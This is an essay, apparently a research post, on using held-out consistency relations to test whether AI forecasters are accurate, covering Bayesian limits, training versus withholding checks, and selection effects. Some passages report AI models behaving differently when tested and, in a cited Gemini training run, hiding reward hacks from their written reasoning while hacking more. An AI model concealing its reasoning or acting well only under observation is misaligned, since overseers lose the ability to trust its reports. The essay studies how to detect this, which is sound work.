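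A coherent false account is harder to detect than those scattered errors, because its answers satisfy every relation that the true answers satisfy. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* similarly argues that readings from tampered sensors, like the camera in the vault, fit together because someone designed them to look coherent.

### Three explanations and a ceiling

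A calculation shows how much a pass can achieve. Suppose a tester considers three explanations for a model that passes its trained checks:

- Its answers on the subject are almost all correct (50%).
- Its answers fit the trained relations only (30%).
- Its answers form a coherent false account (20%).

All three kinds of model pass the trained checks equally often, say 98% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each kind by 0.98 doesn't change their ratios, so the tester learns nothing about which kind the model is, however many of these checks it passes.

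On a held-out check the pass rates are 95%, 20% and 95%. The correct model sometimes fails because a few of its answers are wrong, and the model with the false account makes similar slips. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "correct" after one pass is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.475 / 0.725 ≈ 66%

A second pass raises the probability of "correct" to 70%, and a third raises it to 71%. Each pass makes the fitted explanation less likely, but correct answers and a coherent false account gain in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 50 to 20. No number of passes can therefore raise "correct" above 50/70, or about 71%.

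An anchor question can break this ceiling, because its answer is known independently. Suppose the correct model answers it correctly with a probability of 95%, and each of the other two with a probability of 50%. After one held-out pass and one correct anchor, the probability of "correct" is

(0.475 × 0.95) / (0.475 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 0.5) ≈ 78%

| Evidence | Correct | Fitted to trained relations | Coherent false account |
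|---|---|---|---|
| Trained passes only | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| One held-out pass | 65.5% | 8.3% | 26.2% |
| Two held-out passes | 70.1% | 1.9% | 28.0% |
| Unlimited held-out passes | 71.4% | 0% | 28.6% |
| One held-out pass, one correct anchor | 78.3% | 5.2% | 16.5% |
| One held-out pass, four correct anchors | 96.1% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| One held-out pass, one wrong anchor | 16.0% | 20.2% | 63.9% |
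| One held-out failure | 9.1% | 87.3% | 3.6% |

One correct anchor raises the probability of "correct" more here than any number of additional held-out passes would. The held-out pass was still useful, because without it the same anchor would have raised that probability only from 50% to 66%.

### What the calculation assumes

The numbers are made up, and the ceiling depends on how likely the tester thought a coherent false account was at the start. If the starting probabilities were 50%, 45% and 5%, the ceiling would be 91%. A tester who thinks correct models are rare should also expect a single weak test to add little confidence. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* concedes that if only 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned AIs pass twice as often as the rest, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%.

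The calculation also assumes that test results are independent once we know which explanation is true. This is doubtful for repeated checks of one relation. A pass rate of 20% might mean that every fitted model passes a fifth of its checks, or that one fitted model in five has learned the relation and passes nearly all of them. If one in five passes every check and the rest pass none, later passes on that relation add no evidence, and the probability of "correct" stays at 66%. A pass on a different relation would add more, provided that models that learn one relation don't usually learn the other.

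Anchors must be independent in the same way. Four anchors about one famous event provide closer to one anchor's worth of evidence than four. The model must also treat anchors like other questions. If a false account matches the truth wherever people can check it, it also gets anchors right 95% of the time. One held-out pass and one correct anchor then bring the probability of "correct" to only 68%, and no number of anchors can raise it above 71%.

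The ceiling comes from assuming that a false account passes as often as a true one. If false accounts were slightly harder to keep consistent and passed 85% of the time, ten independent passes would raise the probability that the account is correct to 88%. A tester could use this difference only after measuring it, which requires models known to hold false accounts.

The three explanations may not cover every case. A model that passes 60 of 100 held-out checks fits none of them well, since each implies a pass rate of either 95% or 20%. The model may be right about some subjects and merely fitted on others, much as Qwen2.5-7B was coherent about capitals but not about mountains. The tester would then do better to run the calculation separately for each subject.

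### Reading a held-out failure

Failing a held-out check is clearer evidence than passing one. Like any violation, a failure proves that there is an error somewhere in the group. In the example, it also makes fitting the most likely explanation, at 87%.

Passing the trained checks didn't affect the calculation, but it helps explain a failure on the held-out one. A model that fails the "but" relation on questions about the bill and the minister might simply be unreliable on such questions. If it satisfies negation, equivalence and "and" on the same events, general unreliability is a poor explanation, and it seems more likely that its answers are consistent only on the relations it was trained on.

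But a failure can't show which answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives 50% to the bill passing, 30% to the minister resigning without the bill passing, and 60% to at least one of the two events happening. The "but" relation fails because the first two answers add up to 80%, not 60%. Lowering the first answer to 30%, lowering the second to 10%, or raising the third to 80% would each repair it. The trained relations don't show which change is right. The model gives 50% to the bill not passing, which matches its first answer, and 40% to neither event happening, which matches its third, but it was trained to make these answers match, and they would match whether the originals were right or wrong.

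It's also unsafe to assume that the model got the more complicated question wrong. Liu and colleagues compared OpenAI o3's answers on two rewritten versions of the same logic problems. The model got only one version right in 12.5% of problems and only the other in 10.8%, so when the two answers disagreed, neither was much more likely to be right. Overlapping checks can help locate the error. If the bill appears in ten failed groups and the other events pass whenever they are grouped without it, the answer about the bill is the most likely to be wrong.

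How strongly a failure suggests fitting depends on how often accurate models fail. In Gu and Chen's tests, GPT-5.4-mini was accurate in ordinary wording but got every version of a question right only about 60% of the time. If correct models and those with a coherent false account passed a held-out check 60% of the time, one failure would leave the probability of "correct" at 38% and "fitted" at 46%, which is close to undecided. The pattern of failures can help distinguish them. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 got all versions right for 86.6% of the questions, but for 97.7% once Gu and Chen excluded questions that depended on quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Failures concentrated in one kind of question suggest a specific weakness, while a model fitted to its trained relations should fail the held-out one on most subjects.

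The tester should also check that the fault isn't in the test. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one of the answer options was a Cyrillic letter that the software confused with the start of the Russian word for "true", so it recorded answers backwards. Another model's reasoning format took up the first word of the reply, where the software looked for the answer. A filter meant to catch unusable replies missed both problems, and only contradictions between answers in different formats revealed them.

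## Choosing which relations to keep out of training

If a developer trains a model on a consistency relation, the model will give fewer of the wrong answers that violate it. If the developer keeps the relation out of training, those errors remain, and a tester can find them but not fix them. For example, a forecaster that gives 70% to rain and 50% to no rain could learn to fix the contradiction if it were trained on negation. Without that training, the contradiction remains, but people who see it know not to rely on either number. It's hard to get both benefits from one relation, because passing a consistency check means little once the model has been trained to pass it.

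### The case for training broadly

Pres and colleagues want developers to train for consistency in general instead of fixing one failure at a time. Judging whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a correct answer, so existing language models can generate the related questions and judge the answers. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency will spread beyond the trained relations. They also argue that as the constraints cover more kinds of questions, a deceptive strategy becomes harder to sustain and easier for an auditor to notice.

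As an alternative to joint training with ordinary objectives, they suggest guarding against evasive answers by adding consistency training at the end, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the earlier model gave an event 90%, moving to 85% to settle a contradiction adds a penalty of about 0.01, while an evasive move to 50% adds about 0.51. This discourages evasion, but the penalty is just as large for abandoning a 90% that was badly wrong.

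Pres and colleagues worry that a model under strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might learn to represent what kind of system it is and how people treat it, because doing so is efficient. Such a model might recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They don't think this should stop consistency training, but they call tests for deception essential for any model that has gone through it. So even if developers train for consistency broadly, they still need some tests that they haven't trained on.

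Consistency could plausibly spread from the relations a model is trained on to those kept out of training, but there is little evidence for this so far. When Dragonevskiy trained models against a bettor, coherence improved on only one of the two held-out relations.

### When withholding pays

Training on a check changes both the share of training runs that produce a good model and how well the check distinguishes good models from bad ones. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers have to weigh these effects together, and that neither always withholding the check nor always training on it is right.

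In the earlier example with pass rates of 90% and 30%, a pass on an untrained relation raised the chance that a model was accurate from 50% to 75%, but a pass after training on that relation barely raised it. Training on the relation therefore gives a better final model only if it raises the share of accurate models from 50% to more than 74%.

This comparison assumes that the developer can discard models that fail the check. When the relation is kept out of training, it takes 1.7 runs on average to get a model that passes, which may be too many if each run costs $10 billion, as in the post's hypothetical. A developer who can afford only one run, and will deploy the model even if it fails the check, should train on the relation if doing so raises the share of accurate models at all.

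Even then, the developer can use a withheld relation to check the deployed model's answers and set aside any that contradict each other. The post also suggests using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training methods work before starting the expensive run. This seems like the best use of a withheld relation, since small models cost little to train and the lesson applies to every later run, if large models respond to the method in the same way.

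### The penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Training can affect a signal that people rely on for monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the written reasoning as well. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

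According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

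If hacks increased by the same 26% as those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from about 89 to 80. Counting only the hacks the model mentioned would have shown a slight improvement while the total got worse.

Consistency training carries the same risk, because penalising contradictions may reduce them without making answers more accurate. Google could see the problem only because it also looked at the solutions themselves, which served the same purpose as a held-out check.

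The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A model that stops contradicting itself may have corrected a real error, while one that merely stops mentioning a shortcut has not. Developers also have many relations and can train on only some of them, whereas a model produces only one written record of its reasoning. The Gemini result is a good reason to keep some relations out of training, but not all of them.

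### What makes a relation worth withholding

A relation is a good candidate to keep out of training if it doesn't follow from the trained ones, because otherwise a model could pass by learning those thoroughly. Evasive answers should also fail it, or a model that assigns 50% to everything will look coherent. Passing it should also have correlated with accuracy in models that weren't trained on it, since a tester has no other reason to treat a pass as good evidence of accuracy.

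The table applies these tests to the ten relations in the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, assuming the developer trains on negation, "and" and paraphrase (extended to all logically equivalent questions). For each relation, the researchers measured the correlation between incoherence and accuracy four times, using two measures of incoherence on two sets of questions. One measure is arbitrage profit. The other is the number of standard deviations between the answers and those of a forecaster who estimates every probability by sampling from one coherent model of the world. The last column gives the lowest and highest of the four correlations.

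| Relation | Follows from the trained relations? | 50% to everything | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Trained | Passes | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| Paraphrase | Trained | Passes | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| And | Trained | Passes | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Consequence | Yes | Passes | 0.21 to 0.52 |
| Or | Yes | Passes | −0.31 to 0.24 |
| And-or | No | Passes | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Expected evidence | No | Passes | −0.11 to 0.77 |
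| But | No | Fails | 0.20 to 0.77 |
| Double conditional | No | Fails | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Conditional | No | Fails | 0.69 to 0.92 |

Only the two conditional relations do well in every column. The "But" relation comes next, although its correlation with accuracy varied a lot. Negation is a natural choice for training because its questions are easy to generate and the developer gives up little evidence by using it.

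### Why conditional probability is a strong candidate

Withholding one relation also limits what else a developer can train on. The double conditional follows from applying the conditional relation twice, first to A and B and then to "A and B" and C. A developer who wants to reserve either relation for testing should therefore withhold both.

The developer can train on the other eight relations without ensuring that the model satisfies the conditional one. Suppose a model has perfectly coherent probabilities for events and their combinations but ignores the word "given", so it answers "B given A" as if asked only about B. It assigns 50% to the trade bill passing, 40% to the minister resigning and 5% to both, because the minister is unlikely to resign after a victory. Expected evidence holds, since the model assigns the bill 50% whether or not the minister resigns, and any average of 50% and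 50% is 50%. The seven relations without conditions also hold. But the model clearly fails the conditional relation, which requires 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to equal 0.05, and the arbitrage profit is about 0.057.

This failure appears only if the events are connected. If the bill had no bearing on the minister's future, the model could ignore the condition and still be right. Paleka and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 possible combinations of questions by their relevance to one another, and kept the top 200 for each check. A tester who withholds the conditional relation should similarly choose questions that are relevant to one another.

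The high correlations come from about a dozen forecasters built on models from 2024, so developers should measure them again on current models before relying on them. A model that treats every event as an independent coin toss passes both conditional relations, so a tester also needs anchor questions. Expected evidence doesn't logically imply the conditional relation, but patching a forecaster on expected evidence made it more consistent on both conditional relations, so training on expected evidence might make them less informative as a held-out test.

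Withholding the conditional relation would also leave errors uncorrected in forecasts of what would happen given each choice. People often need these forecasts to decide what to do.

### Picking the best of 32 runs

A held-out relation can become less useful as a test even if nobody trains on it, because developers can still use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 32 versions of a model, tests each on the conditional relation and keeps the one with the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best will be about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on average, even if all 32 versions are equally accurate and their scores differ only by luck.

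If score and accuracy have a correlation of r and a roughly linear relationship, the winner's expected accuracy is

expected accuracy = r × 2.07 standard deviations above the mean

With r at 0.5 this is about 1.03. Selection has helped, but only half as much as the score suggests. The gap widens as the developer tries more versions:

| Versions tried | Winner's score | Winner's accuracy if r = 0.5 | Winner's accuracy if r = 0.2 |
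|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

The benchmark's 0.92 is probably too high to use as r, because it was measured across models of very different ability from several companies. Versions of one model differ much less in ability, so luck and quirks account for more of the variation in their scores.

Testing the winner on fresh questions helps only partly. With r at 0.5, accuracy explains a quarter of the variance in scores. Suppose luck in the choice of test questions explains another quarter, and the remaining half comes from lasting habits unrelated to accuracy, such as how reliably a version handles the word "given". On fresh questions the winner should keep three quarters of its lead, or about 1.55 standard deviations. Habits would account for two thirds of that remaining lead, so the result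 may reassure the developer more than it should.

### Whether selecting is safer than training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that selecting with a test differs in kind from training on it. In its example, Alice and Bob both plan to give a French speaker £1,000,000. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds". Nobody could prepare for the test, so the first person to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation and collects the money.

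If the 32 runs are independent, this argument also holds for the best of them. A version that scores 2.07 has the same expected accuracy whether it was the only run or the best of 32. In both cases, the developer has to multiply the score by r to get the expected accuracy.

The post acknowledges that real developers use earlier results to decide what to try next and usually aim for the highest score they can get. Each round then favours whatever raised the score, including habits unrelated to accuracy, so r falls. This should still happen more slowly than in training, because choosing one of 32 runs conveys at most five bits of information about the test, whereas training can adjust billions of parameters to thousands of groups of questions.

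*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that the runs aren't independent, because the same people develop them with similar methods and data. Suppose a developer's approach has a 10% chance of working. If it works, every run produces an accurate model, and otherwise none does. Accurate models pass 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10%. If the first run passes, its model has a 50% chance of being accurate. If two runs fail and the third passes, the chance is only about 1%, because the failures count against the approach that all three share. A developer who reported only the run that passed would mislead readers into thinking the chance was 50%.

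Selecting seems safer than training, but the evidence from a pass after selection is as strong as it appears only if the runs were independent. Testers should therefore record how many versions a developer tried and how the others scored.

### Keeping the test questions sealed

Statisticians have a method for slowing the wear that comes from reusing the same questions. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analysed a procedure called Thresholdout, which lets an analyst query a held-out dataset repeatedly, even when each query depends on earlier answers. For consistency checks it could work like this:

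1. The tester prepares two sets of questions for the held-out relation, an open set that the developer can see and a sealed one.
2. For each new version of the model, the tester computes the score on both.
3. If the two scores roughly agree, the tester reports only the open one, so the developer learns almost nothing about the sealed questions.
4. If they clearly differ, the tester reports the sealed score with some random noise added.

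If a version has an average arbitrage profit of 0.020 on the open set and 0.022 on the sealed set, the tester reports 0.020. If another version scores 0.005 on the open set and 0.030 on the sealed set, its good result was specific to the open questions, and the tester reports about 0.030. The sealed set is used up after a fixed number of such corrections. If corrections are rare, the number of sealed questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions tested.

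The method guarantees that reported scores stay close to what the model would score on all questions of the same kind. It protects against luck in the choice of questions, but not against behaviors that raise the score on every such question without improving accuracy. Those behaviors mattered more in the example of the 32 runs.

### Random, adversarial and replacement checks

A tester could draw relations at random from a large family instead of keeping one relation secret. Paleka and colleagues suggest random sampling as an efficient way to train on more checks, but testers could use it too. Three yes-or-no events have 2³ = 8 possible combined outcomes, and each set of these outcomes defines a question, so there are 2⁸ = 256 questions. A tester could pick several at random and work out which probabilities for them are consistent.

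Random draws would stop a model from preparing for particular combinations, but the relations are less varied than they look. Negation, equivalence and "but" together imply every relation between unconditional probabilities. For example, if A implies B, then B is equivalent to "A or B". The probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus that of "B but not A", so B can't be less probable than A. A developer who has trained a model on those three relations has in principle trained it on all the others. Random draws would then mainly measure how reliably the model applies what it has learned.

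Paleka and colleagues propose using a second AI system as an adversary, which would find rare contradictions much faster than random testing. If 10 of 1,000 groups contain a contradiction, a random sample of 100 will include about one of them, while a good adversary might find all ten. But a tester can't use the adversary's results to estimate how often the model contradicts itself, because the adversary searches for failures instead of sampling at random.

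An adversary rewarded for every failed check can also score well by writing groups of questions that aren't related in the stated way, which the model would rightly answer "inconsistently". Paleka and colleagues needed a second language-model pass to reject faulty groups even when nobody was deliberately writing them. Even a skilled adversary will find nothing wrong with a coherent false account if it can test only logical relations. An adversary therefore seems more useful for improving a model during training than for certifying one afterwards.

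The remaining option is to move a withheld relation into training once developers have selected on it heavily, and withhold a new one. The model then eventually benefits from every relation. But there are few relations to withhold, because once the conditional relation joins negation, equivalence and "but" in training, every other rule of ordinary probability follows from the trained ones.

Testers would then need checks other than rules that connect stated probabilities. Paleka and colleagues mention asking a model which of two events is more likely and comparing its answer with the probabilities it gives for each event separately. They also suggest checking decisions, for instance whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A model with perfectly coherent probabilities could still fail either check.

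Nobody knows yet how well these new relations track accuracy, and measuring this requires questions with known answers. Paleka and colleagues have released a benchmark of 3,000 checks built from questions about events up to 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can test whether the forecasters most consistent on these questions were also the most accurate.
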